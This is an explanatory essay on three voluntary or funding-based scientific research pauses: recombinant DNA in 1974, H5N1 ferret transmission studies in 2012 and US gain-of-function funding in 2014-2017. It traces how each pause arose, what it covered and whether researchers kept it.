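# Voluntary scientific research moratoria and whether they held

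## Three research pauses and what it means for one to hold

A research moratorium, or pause, is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research. One is usually called when an experiment looks dangerous but nobody has measured the danger yet. In 1974 biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. This was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In 2012 flu researchers stopped work that made a bird flu virus, H5N1, more transmissible. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld new money from a broader set of virus experiments, known as gain-of-function research.

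### The research and who pays for it

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973 they could put it into *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories work with, and the bacterium would copy it as it multiplied. That gave biologists a new way to study genes, and perhaps a way to use bacteria to manufacture substances. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) gives insulin as an example of what researchers hoped to produce, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the idea of making human hormones this way to a Stanford graduate student's 1969 proposal. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so a strain with a harmful new gene might not stay in the laboratory.

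H5N1 is a bird flu that spreads poorly between people. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, puts the death rate at over 50% among the few people who had caught it, probably from infected birds. By late 2011, two groups had tried to find out whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans.

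"Gain-of-function" is the most ambiguous of these terms. U.S. Government (2014), a list of frequently asked questions about the funding pause, defined it as any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity. Taken literally, that includes a harmless bacterium modified to make insulin. In arguments about the pauses, the term nearly always refers to the much smaller group of experiments that worried people, those that may make a virus more harmful or more transmissible. Epstein traces a shouting match at a Senate hearing in July 2021 to confusion over the term's meaning. Senator Rand Paul, who used it for any work that increased a virus's harmful properties, insisted that the US had funded gain-of-function research at a laboratory in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who then directed the US infectious disease institute, insisted that it had not, using the term only for work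 that met the government's threshold for special review.

Fauci's institute is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. NIH was involved in all three cases. In the 1970s it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, as the National Library of Medicine notes, and it later sponsored both ferret studies. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel that advises the US government on legitimate life-science research that somebody could misuse. It has 25 voting members, and *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists their fields, which range from microbiology to law enforcement. The NSABB reviewed the two ferret papers before publication and later advised on the policy that replaced the funding pause. Its role is advisory and, as Epstein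 points out, it had no legal authority to control what the journals printed.

### The three pauses

| Pause | Who called it | Whom it addressed | Start | End | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences | Scientists throughout the world | 26 July 1974 | 27 February 1975, at the close of the Asilomar conference | Voluntary pause |
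| H5N1 transmission | 39 flu researchers | The signers themselves; NIH and other US agencies said they would abide by it too | 20 January 2012 | 23 January 2013, except for work in the US or with US funding, which had to wait longer | Voluntary pause |
| Gain-of-function | The US government | Researchers who wanted or already had US government money, with an appeal to everyone else | 17 October 2014 | 19 December 2017, for the US health department, which includes NIH | Funding pause, plus a request for a voluntary one |

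A pause's exit condition is the date, event or decision that ends it, and the three pauses had quite different ones. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) set no date in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, known as the Berg letter. They asked other scientists to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them, and they proposed an international meeting early the following year. That meeting, the Asilomar conference, brought some 150 people to the Californian coast for four days in February 1975. "Asilomar" has since become shorthand for the whole episode, so the order of events is easy to get wrong. Even CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, dates the moratorium to 1975. The pause had begun about seven months before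 the conference, where scientists decided how to end it.

The flu researchers announced a pause of 60 days, but it lasted just over a year. In February 2012, a World Health Organization consultation recommended continuing it until the authorities had clarified the safety conditions for further work. *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, reports that researchers agreed to this extension, which replaced the deadline with a condition. The letter that ended the pause, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), had 40 signers, one more than the letter that began it.

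The U.S. Government (2014) announced that the third pause would end when the government itself adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, which it hoped to do in less than a year. It took three years and two months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause only for NIH grants, after the health department had issued its own review policy. Epstein notes that no other department followed, so on paper the pause stayed in force for the rest of the government.

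### A promise and a funding condition

In a voluntary pause, researchers or companies stop their own work, with no legal penalty for continuing. The people who called the first two pauses were restraining their own work. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped carry out the first gene-cloning experiments the year before, signed the Berg letter. Fouchier and Kawaoka signed the flu letter. Each gave up a lead in a competitive field and had to trust that rivals elsewhere would not take advantage of the pause.

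In a funding pause, the funder withholds money but does not forbid the work. A researcher who thinks the pause is foolish will probably stop anyway if the laboratory has no other money for the experiment, but one with private or foreign money may lawfully continue. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, Stanford law professor Hank Greely called the 2014 pause a "kind of" Asilomar, but distinguished it because the government had decided it from the top down, whereas the scientists of 1974 had imposed the stop on themselves.

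This limits what the 2014 case can show. If every laboratory on US grants had dropped the work, that would show that the laboratories needed the money and that the funder meant what it said. It would show very little about whether scientists restrain themselves when they could continue without losing funding. Epstein also explains that the US executive branch cannot bind privately funded research by policy alone and needs a law, or new regulations under an existing one.

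The 2014 funding pause was, however, partly voluntary. The government stopped projects that it ran under contract, but it only asked for a voluntary pause in experiments already under way on a grant. It also asked laboratories without US funding to join in. The pause is therefore a modest test of self-restraint among researchers who already had grants.

The two voluntary pauses were not free of government pressure either. According to CIDRAP News, Fouchier acknowledged in 2012 that he and the others who began the flu pause were concerned that the government might stop the research. Government limits on some of the work also outlasted that pause. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP News, 2013) reported that, on the day the pause ended, Fouchier expected to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund. Kawaoka, who had joined him in declaring the pause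 over, said that his own work still had to wait for the US agencies to finish their guidelines.

### Kept, coverage and effect

People who ask whether a moratorium "held" usually mean one of three things, and a good deal of disagreement comes from confusing them.

One test is whether researchers kept the pause, meaning that nobody it addressed did any of the work it covered before it ended. The test is strict, because a single experiment is enough to break the pause. It is also narrow, because it does not count work just outside the definition or work by people the pause never addressed. The National Library of Medicine says that scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, which is a claim about this test only. The claim is hard to prove, because the evidence for a kept pause is mostly an absence of reports, and researchers who broke it would have had good reason to say nothing.

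Coverage is the share of people able to do the dangerous work whom the pause reached. The denominator is hard to estimate because it includes everyone with the skill, equipment and material, even those who never heard of the pause or who rejected it. Coverage can also change during a pause as more laboratories learn the technique. The denominator was probably small for the flu experiments, since the researchers who ended that pause told reporters that only a limited number of countries had such studies. It was probably larger for recombinant DNA, because the Berg letter says that several groups were already planning to use the method.

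Effect is what the pause changed in safety, rules or knowledge. Delay alone does not count, because if everyone stops for a year, learns nothing, writes no rules and then resumes, the same risk arrives a year later. Effect is the most contestable of the tests because judging it requires guessing what would have happened without the pause. For example, new rules might have come anyway, or reassuring data might have come sooner if the experiments had continued.

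An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that ten laboratories in the world can carry out a risky experiment on a wheat fungus. Six of them sign a one-year pause, and all six honour it. In the fifth month, one of the other four does the experiment and publishes the result. Nobody has used the time to draft rules or study the hazard. The pause covered 60% of the laboratories, which was not enough, and it had almost no effect except that six laboratories lost a year. A journalist could truthfully write that scientists had honoured the moratorium, even though it had failed to prevent the experiment.

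In a second version of the story, all ten laboratories sign, and one cheats in the eleventh month. By then the others have paid for a study showing that the fungus dies quickly outside a greenhouse, and they have agreed on how to contain it in the meantime. This pause fails the first test outright, but it had full coverage and left the field with new knowledge and rules. Most people who care about the wheat would prefer this pause to the first.

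Three cases are still a small sample. Greely, writing while the funding pause was still running, thought that a couple of examples were too few to support any conclusion about whether the Asilomar process works. People still draw lessons from it, most recently for artificial intelligence, where some company leaders have begun to call for a slowdown. In an October item for the American broadcaster NPR, *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow those scientists' example. The obstacle described in the item is one of coverage, a collective action problem in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

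## What set the pauses off

Late in 1971, Paul Berg postponed one of his own experiments after a younger researcher he did not know telephoned to object to it. More than two years later, he asked other scientists to hold off too.

### Berg's abandoned experiment

Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to study how genes work in mammals. Biologists had learned a great deal about bacteria by using viruses to carry genes from one bacterium to another, but they knew of no virus that would do the same in mammalian cells. Berg hoped to make one from SV40, a monkey virus with only a few genes. But SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. The plan came to include putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli*. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, was keen on this because the bacteria would copy the DNA as they multiplied.

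In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, where the microbiologist Robert Pollack was teaching. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) dates Pollack's call to Berg to 28 June. Pollack objected that SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. A bacterium with the virus's genes might escape from the laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer as an infection. Each of these steps was a guess, but Pollack thought the possibility was bad enough to object, and he later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

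Berg was outraged at first, and Mertz remembers him asking who this kook was. He also had grounds to object, since he knew, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects and that the virus had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine without apparent harm.

Berg then spent some months asking friends, colleagues and NIH virologists what they thought. According to Fredrickson, some felt that there was a line in manipulating genes that nobody should cross until biologists knew more. In an old interview replayed in the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg said that there was no hard data but he could not convince himself the experiment was free of risk. He would have taken the risk if it had been his alone, but he doubted that he had the right to take it for the people who worked around him.

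Fredrickson dates the decision to autumn 1971, and the podcast puts it in December. Berg told his co-workers it was a postponement. It became indefinite the following spring, when David Jackson, the postdoctoral researcher who had made the joined DNA, left to start his own laboratory.

Accounts differ on what Berg gave up. The National Library of Medicine says he had never planned to put his recombinants into bacteria deliberately. Fredrickson describes that step as part of the proposed experiment, and Berg's own account is closer to Fredrickson's. In the oral history by Berg and Hughes, he says his group decided against the step because they could not be sure the resulting bacterium would stay in the laboratory. He also says the experiment would have failed. Although nobody knew it in 1971, the way his group had joined the DNA had destroyed its ability to copy itself in *E. coli*, so the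 bacterium Pollack feared would probably never have carried the new genes for long.

The decision stayed among specialists because Berg's group had the enzymes and skill to do the work, and most other laboratories had neither. Berg recalled that his critics were relieved once he had stopped. His laboratory's decision effectively covered nearly the whole field, so there was no reason yet to ask anyone else to pause.

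A much more public warning in 1969 had not led to a pause. Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard and his colleague James Shapiro isolated a single gene from a bacterium, then called a press conference and denounced their own achievement because they feared eugenics and designer babies. Some scientists responded with anger and others with amusement. Beckwith and Shapiro were worried about what society might eventually do with genetics, so their colleagues had no particular experiment to put off. Pollack probably got further partly because he objected to a specific experiment that one laboratory was about to do.

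In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, at the same Californian conference centre that would host a better-known meeting two years later. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case of the viruses causing cancer in people. They disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the people who died might have no connection with the experiments. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

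### From a conference vote to a public letter

The question reopened because the work became easy, not because of new evidence of harm. Mertz found a shortcut that, as she put it, turned recombinant DNA from something that probably nobody outside Stanford could make into a possible science project for a bright high school student. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, then went further than Berg had. They put joined DNA carrying genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* and showed that the bacteria copied it.

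Boyer described the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. An audience member called out that they could now combine any DNA. Later that day, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. With only half a day of the conference left, Singer and Söll gave the subject about half an hour on the last morning, and those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

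The participants voted twice. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes Singer's 1975 account that they agreed overwhelmingly to write to the Academy and then, by a smaller but still substantial majority, to publish the letter. Some scientists were evidently less willing to raise the worry publicly than with the Academy.

The wording of the letter also became more cautious. In an early draft, Singer and Söll (1973) stated flatly that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. In the published version, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0*, they wrote that nobody had established a hazard but that prudence suggested taking the possibility seriously. This was a fairer account of what was known, but it was also less alarming, and few people outside the field noticed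 when *Science* printed the letter in September 1973. Victor McElheny, who covered the controversy for the *New York Times*, first heard of it the following April.

The Academy was slow to act on the letter. Its president passed it to a new life sciences division, where a senior official, Paul Marks, replied that he was as worried about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards. Singer suggested that Berg lead a study. In January 1974 Berg proposed a one-day planning meeting of fewer than ten people. Richard Roblin, who remembered the letter while preparing a lecture on bioethics, wrote to the Academy that March to ask what had become of it. The Academy referred him to Berg, who invited him to the meeting.

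By the time Berg's group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974, other laboratories were asking for the materials. Cohen had the only plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, known to be suitable for this work, and colleagues kept writing to ask for it. Berg got telephone calls every day. He later said that a caller would describe "some kind of a horror experiment" and turn out not to have thought about the danger. He had been in much the same position when Pollack rang him.

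Many of the newcomers were biochemists with no training in handling dangerous microbes. Berg told Hughes that everyone drew up virus solutions by mouth, and that biochemists commonly poured leftover *E. coli* down the drain. A public letter was partly a way to reach such people, since Berg could not have telephoned most of them.

Seven scientists attended the MIT meeting: Berg, Roblin, Watson, David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Berg remembered Zinder saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Berg told Discover magazine that the group did not really know whether there was any danger, and decided that the only honest thing was to write to their friends and suggest putting some experiments on hold. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the letter that resulted, also describes the risk as potential rather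 than demonstrated.

The group grew from seven participants to eleven signers because of an argument about whose work would suffer. Fredrickson, drawing on an earlier history by John Lear, reports that Cohen had asked to join the committee but Berg had turned him down, saying it would consist of cancer researchers. When Cohen learned that none of the participants at MIT had been an expert on plasmids, he feared the committee would single out his field and threatened to write a rival letter with Boyer. Berg then asked Cohen to sign. Other Stanford scientists asked to be included too, and Berg eventually invited David Hogness, Ronald Davis and Boyer to sign.

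The Academy's president did not want the document to look like a private letter between colleagues, so in late May the group became an official committee. Reviewers helped shift the document's emphasis from the signers' self-sacrifice to a call for all scientists to join them. The committee presented the document at a press conference on 18 July 1974, about three years after Pollack's call.

### The ferret studies

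By the time the public heard about the flu experiments, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups had finished them. Fouchier described his ferret results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Fouchier argued that the findings could help countries stamp out dangerous strains and test drugs and vaccines.

The first dispute was about whether to publish the research in full. In December 2011 the NSABB urged both journals to leave out key portions, because its members feared that terrorists or others could use the details to make a weapon. Michael Osterholm, a board member, also worried about safety. He told CIDRAP News that he trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to do the work safely, but not everyone who might copy it, including vaccine companies and universities with weaker precautions. He wanted to find a way to share the details only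 with people who needed them.

The board reversed itself in March 2012. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, while 6 of 18 members still opposed publishing certain details of Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

The board's request to withhold details had made the experiments notorious. In January 2012 a *New York Times* editorial argued that the research should never have been done. Much of the public fear was that the viruses would escape, and withholding details could not prevent that because the viruses already existed. The flu researchers announced their pause on 20 January, about a month after the board's request, and cited the public debate as a reason.

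### The accidents of 2014

The third pause followed a run of accidents, none of which made anyone ill. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had passed on samples it wrongly believed were dead. On 1 July government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. Days later the CDC disclosed that one of its flu laboratories had contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to another government laboratory.

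NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites recent biosafety incidents at government laboratories as the reason for reassessing the risks and benefits. The three incidents were only loosely connected to gain-of-function research. None came from an experiment to make a virus more transmissible, and anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person. But they showed that staff at well-funded, closely regulated laboratories make mistakes, and a similar mistake with an enhanced flu virus could be far worse. The H5N1 shipment was the most relevant of the three because it involved the same type of virus as the ferret studies.

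The Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and issued a statement on 14 July. The group cited the accidents and called for a curb on experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do such work safely.

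The demand for an assessment dated from the flu pause, well before the accidents drew attention to it. When that pause ended in January 2013, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright complained to CIDRAP News that nobody had carried out an independent assessment, and a *Nature* editorial made the same point.

### Timing and callers

Because the harm feared in 1974 was hypothetical, scientists could call for a pause before anyone had done the experiment that started the worry, but they also had no pressing reason to hurry. Thirteen months passed between the Gordon Conference vote and the press conference, and in that time Cohen, Boyer and their colleagues put toad DNA into *E. coli*. Scientists finally called for the pause when they did because an easy technique was spreading.

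The flu researchers acted much faster, but only after they had already made the viruses that caused the alarm. Outsiders could hardly have objected sooner because they had not heard of the experiments, though NIH could have, since it had funded both studies. Richard Webby, one of the flu researchers, said when the pause ended that scientists needed to discuss the importance of such work earlier in the process.

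The accidents largely determined the timing of the 2014 funding pause. The government announced it on 17 October, about three months after the last disclosure.

What triggered each pause also affected who called for it. In the early 1970s only specialists knew enough to imagine the danger, so the warning had to come from people close to the work. Like Berg and Cohen, Fouchier and Kawaoka paused their own work, but they did so while defending finished experiments against critics. Their pause looks more like an attempt to calm a dispute than a warning.

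Lipsitch did not do the experiments he wanted to stop, so he and his allies had to persuade someone with power over the work. The US government paid for much of it and also ran the laboratories whose recent accidents had embarrassed it. Most of the researchers who stood to lose money had played no part in those accidents.

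## What each pause stopped and what it left alone

Whether a researcher broke a pause depends on exactly what it covered. All three texts are short and left room for argument. The Berg letter takes up one page of *Science*, the flu researchers defined their pause in three sentences, and the government had to explain its own a few weeks later in a set of frequently asked questions.

### The Berg letter

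*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, signed by Berg and ten others, made four recommendations, only one of which asked anybody to stop work. The others called for care with some further experiments, an advisory committee at NIH, and an international meeting, which was held at Asilomar.

The signers asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new ways to resist antibiotics or make toxins. They asked researchers not to build plasmids that might carry genes for these traits into strains without them, and not to combine resistance to several medically useful antibiotics unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature.

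The other type joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. It included the experiment that Berg had put off in 1971. Much like Pollack, the signers feared that such work could spread cancer.

The signers were more lenient about joining an animal's own DNA to a plasmid or to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. They said such plans should be "carefully weighed" and not undertaken lightly, but they did not ask anyone to defer them. They urged caution because many animal cells contain sequences also found in some tumour viruses. This was a weaker form of the worry that had led them to defer the virus experiments.

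Several signers had already done the kind of experiment that the letter treated more leniently. The letter cites work with toad DNA by Cohen, Boyer and their colleagues, and unpublished results with fruit fly DNA by Hogness, Davis and Boyer. But it also restricted work with antibiotic resistance genes, which Cohen and Boyer had done too, so it would be a little unfair to conclude that the signers had drawn the line to spare their own research. Still, a laboratory could keep the pause and put animal genes into *E. coli* throughout.

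Suppose a biologist in the summer of 1974 wants to put assorted fragments of mouse DNA into *E. coli* to study mouse genes. Because the DNA comes from an animal, she only has to weigh the risks. But one fragment may contain a sequence that also occurs in a tumour virus, and she would have to wait if she took the same sequence from the virus. She probably cannot tell in advance which fragments she has.

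Biologists would have to settle doubtful cases themselves, because the signers named nobody to rule on them. The signers wanted the NIH committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways of limiting the spread of the molecules and write guidelines. It would not have judged individual experiments, and in July 1974 it was only a proposal. A cautious biologist might wait, but it would be hard to accuse one who went ahead of breaking the pause.

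It was also unclear whether the pause covered experiments already under way. The signers first asked scientists to join them in "deferring" the work, but at the end of the letter they asked them not to "initiate" it. A group halfway through an experiment could argue that it was not initiating anything. The condition for ending the pause also became looser. The signers first asked for better evaluation or containment, but by the end they wanted only attempts at evaluation and "some resolution" of the outstanding questions.

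Despite these gaps, most researchers could easily tell whether the letter covered their experiment. The signers mostly sorted experiments by where the DNA came from and what it was joined to, which a biologist would normally know before starting. They had few data on a risk they called only potential, so they could hardly have set a limit on how dangerous a molecule might be. Their method was crude, since some viral DNA was surely harmless, but researchers could apply it without predicting the result.

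### The H5N1 statement

The flu researchers defined their pause by the result of the experiment. In the statement that CIDRAP News quoted, they agreed to a 60-day pause on any research on highly pathogenic H5N1 "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals". They also promised not to experiment with live H5N1 viruses, or related hybrids, already shown to spread between ferrets.

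The promise not to experiment on existing viruses mattered most to Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had made them. It also addressed the public's fear of an escape more directly, because laboratory workers are much less likely to catch a virus if nobody is experimenting with it. The stored samples remained, however.

In a third sentence, quoted in Vice's *Much Ado About Bird Flu*, the signers reserved the right to keep assessing how well H5N1 viruses "that emerge in nature" could spread. Laboratories could therefore keep testing strains from birds and patients. They could also continue studying H5N1 vaccines, drugs and how the virus causes disease, provided that this work did not produce a more transmissible virus. Read literally, the statement would have allowed a signer to make H5N1 deadlier, as long as it spread no better. The statement did not apply to other types of bird flu.

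The statement also did not cover publication. The flu researchers offered to stop experiments but, as CIDRAP News noted, did not mention delaying their two papers. According to NIH (2012), members of the NSABB had discussed a separate temporary moratorium on the broad communication of such research.

NIH's summary of the pause differed slightly from the researchers' text. NIH director Francis Collins and Fauci wrote that the pause applied to work enhancing the transmissibility of "highly pathogenic avian influenza viruses", a group that includes more than H5N1. They also left out the hybrids. This was probably loose drafting, but in the same statement they promised that US agencies would abide by the pause. An American researcher working on another dangerous bird flu might reasonably have wondered whether the pause covered that work.

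No referee decided whether the signers kept their promise, so each signer had to judge the work in his or her own laboratory. A US funding agency could presumably also judge work it paid for.

The statement was unclear about natural strains that turned out to be transmissible. If a laboratory received an H5N1 sample from a patient during the pause, the statement clearly allowed it to test whether the virus spread between ferrets. But a virus that did spread would then be one shown to be transmissible in ferrets, and the researchers had promised to do no experiments with live H5N1 viruses of that kind. The word "already" suggests that they meant only the viruses that existed when they signed, and their promise to keep assessing natural strains also suggests that the work could continue. On a strict reading, though, the laboratory would have had to stop just when health officials most wanted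 to know more about the virus.

The pause was also initially limited to 60 days. Fauci told *Nature* that researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium and that 60 days was reasonable as a start. Osterholm, an NSABB member, thought it overambitious to expect an international plan in that time, and the researchers later extended the pause. But its purposes were modest. Fouchier and colleagues later listed them as explaining the benefits of the research, describing the safety measures and giving governments time to review their policies. None of these required new evidence about the danger, whereas the Berg letter had called for the hazards to be evaluated.

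### The 2014 notice

The U.S. government's October 2014 pause covered far more. It applied to influenza viruses and to the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The government explained in November that it meant any influenza virus, including the less dangerous strains. It had chosen these viruses because they threaten human health and can spread by the respiratory route, so they might cause a pandemic. The pause also covered work that made a virus better able to cause disease, even if the virus spread no more easily.

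The central test was whether a project could be "reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more pathogenic or transmissible in mammals via the respiratory route. This depended on what an informed person would expect before the experiment, not on the researcher's intent or the eventual result.

Even official summaries blurred this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress, said the pause applied to research intended to enhance a virus. A summary by the health department, HHS, referred simply to studies that enhance one. These differences could change which studies were covered. If a team wants a faster-growing virus for a vaccine but expects it to be somewhat more harmful too, its work would be covered by the government's actual test but not by a test of intent, because the team does not intend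 the added harm. A test of results would also cover a team that produced a more harmful virus by complete surprise, which the October text did not.

Five days after the announcement, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall complained that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated", according to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014). Epstein records a deeper objection from researchers, that nobody can know a new virus's properties in advance, or the experiment would be unnecessary. He replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on expectations, because finishing the experiment to find out whether to allow it would make no sense. This seems right, but it does not answer Casadevall, because such a rule can still specify how likely the bad result has to be.

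The wording that replaced it is broader. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain dangerous outcomes, and it uses a risk test instead of a list of pathogens.

In 2014, the government exempted the characterisation and testing of natural influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, unless someone could reasonably expect the tests to make a virus more harmful or transmissible. According to the November explanation, computer modelling and most surveillance (the routine monitoring of flu strains) could also continue, as could research on isolated genes if it produced no infectious virus. The head of a funding agency could also approve paused work in writing if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Epstein points out that, because of the word "urgently",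 necessary research that could wait did not qualify.

The request that researchers already on grants pause voluntarily had some force because NIH ruled out both new grants and continuation funding (money for further work on an existing project) for covered work. Researchers who declined could spend the money they had, but they could not count on more for the same experiments. NIH said it would discuss ongoing awards case by case and might suggest redirecting the work to experiments outside the pause.

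The government also said who would decide doubtful cases, which neither of the two earlier texts had done. The funding agency would decide, and at NIH this meant the programme officials who manage grants. NIH first asked the leaders of the 18 projects it had initially picked out to assess whether the pause applied to their work. Officials then discussed the experimental details with them.

Some NSABB members doubted that this would work well. Kenneth Berns feared that, without a narrower definition, some officials would be reluctant to allow questionable research. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher invited to the meeting, worried that laboratories around the world might halt surveillance while they waited for an answer. The government did not explain until the following month that most surveillance should continue.

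At the same meeting, Kawaoka described a borderline case from his own laboratory. Some flu strains grow too poorly to supply enough virus for a vaccine, so the laboratory had produced an H5N1 virus that grew more than ten times better than the natural one but also made mice slightly sicker. Because mice are mammals and the strain was no longer natural, the text probably covered the work if a reasonable person could have expected the extra harm, even though the aim was a vaccine. Further experiments would have been harder to defend because the laboratory now knew about the effect. The work might have qualified for an exception, but only if an agency head considered it urgent. Kawaoka told the board that he had suspended the work voluntarily.

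In 2016 the NSABB recommended a policy that would generally exempt making high-growth strains for vaccines from extra review. The board evidently did not regard this work as the main danger.

### Narrower and wider pauses

A narrow pause is easier to keep because researchers give up less. The flu researchers stopped a small part of their work for what they expected to be two months, and could work on other H5N1 projects in the meantime. The Berg letter asked for more, since it set no end date and addressed every scientist in the world, but it left a large area of cloning open. If it had asked scientists to defer work with animal DNA too, more of them would probably have refused or looked for a way around the pause.

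The 1974 recombinant DNA letter said that animal DNA might carry tumour virus sequences, yet it allowed experiments that could put those sequences into bacteria. For anyone who took the cancer risk seriously, this was a substantial gap. The flu statement did not cover making H5N1 deadlier, but that gap was probably smaller because the virus was already so deadly. The main protection against a pandemic was the virus's poor spread between people, and the signers promised not to weaken that.

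In 2014, some of the people who most wanted a pause thought the government had made it too broad. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for one, told the NSABB that the real concern should be transmissibility, and called pausing surveillance an overreach. Tom Inglesby, who ran a health security centre and also supported the pause, argued that if it covered surveillance and antiviral drug development, the government should narrow it to research on new strains that can spread between people. Kanta Subbarao, a researcher at NIH, expected to halt work on a mouse model of MERS that she considered important for testing treatments.

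Stopping vaccine preparation or the search for MERS treatments probably would have done little to prevent the accident that Lipsitch feared. Excluding these projects would have made the pause easier to obey and saved officials from having to rule on them. But a pause limited to work on transmissibility would not have covered experiments that make an already transmissible flu virus deadlier. Christopher Park of the State Department warned the board that definitions always have some perverse effects.

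Universal compliance would be a greater achievement in 1974 than in 2012, because the Berg letter asked more biologists to give up more than the 2012 pause did.

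## Whether scientists kept the 1974 and 2012 pauses

No one seems to have found an experiment that broke the 1974 or 2012 pause. Accounts of the 1974 pause often include the stronger claim that every scientist complied, which is much harder to know.

### Where the claim about 1974 comes from

The National Library of Medicine gives no source for its statement that scientists "universally observed" the pause. Grace says much the same and cites a 2004 article by Berg, who used the same two words and added that the request had dismayed many scientists. Like Berg, the Library contrasts the compliance with the protests, so its statement probably comes from him too. Both accounts may therefore rest only on what Berg remembered thirty years after the pause.

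Berg was well placed to hear of a breach because he led the committee, corresponded with scientists in the field about the letter and chose who came to Asilomar. But he had also asked for the pause, and its success became part of his reputation. Even without that interest, he could only have reported that he never heard of a breach, since he could not know what every laboratory in the world had done.

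Nobody was responsible for checking whether scientists kept the 1974 pause. Grace notes that nobody enforced it, and Berg's committee had no inspectors or power to send any. People in the same laboratory were the most likely to notice a breach, followed by colleagues who supplied enzymes or plasmids and could ask what they were for. Editors and reviewers would have learned of an experiment only if somebody wrote it up.

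The best direct evidence is a long memorandum from Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama. According to Fredrickson, about a month after the letter appeared, Curtiss sent the signers 16 pages of comments and distributed hundreds of copies to molecular biologists around the world. He endorsed the letter's aims, though not necessarily its scope. He also pledged not to start any experiments with animal viruses and to stop the plasmid experiments he was then doing, even though the letter had left it unclear whether work already under way had to stop. Having told hundreds of colleagues, he would have found it hard to resume the work quietly.

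Some of the pause's critics also acted as if they felt bound by it. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut bacteria, read the version of the letter in *Nature*, where a dropped word made it look as if the signers wanted to ban his long-standing research. He wrote to the journal at once, wishing the signers had been less pompous. Watson signed the letter but soon turned against it, and on the second day at Asilomar he called for the pause to end. In an interview that Grace quotes, he remembered being depressed because he could not see when his experiments would start. He would have had less reason to mind if he had been ignoring the pause. Neither case proves that the critic complied, but this evidence does not depend on Berg's word.

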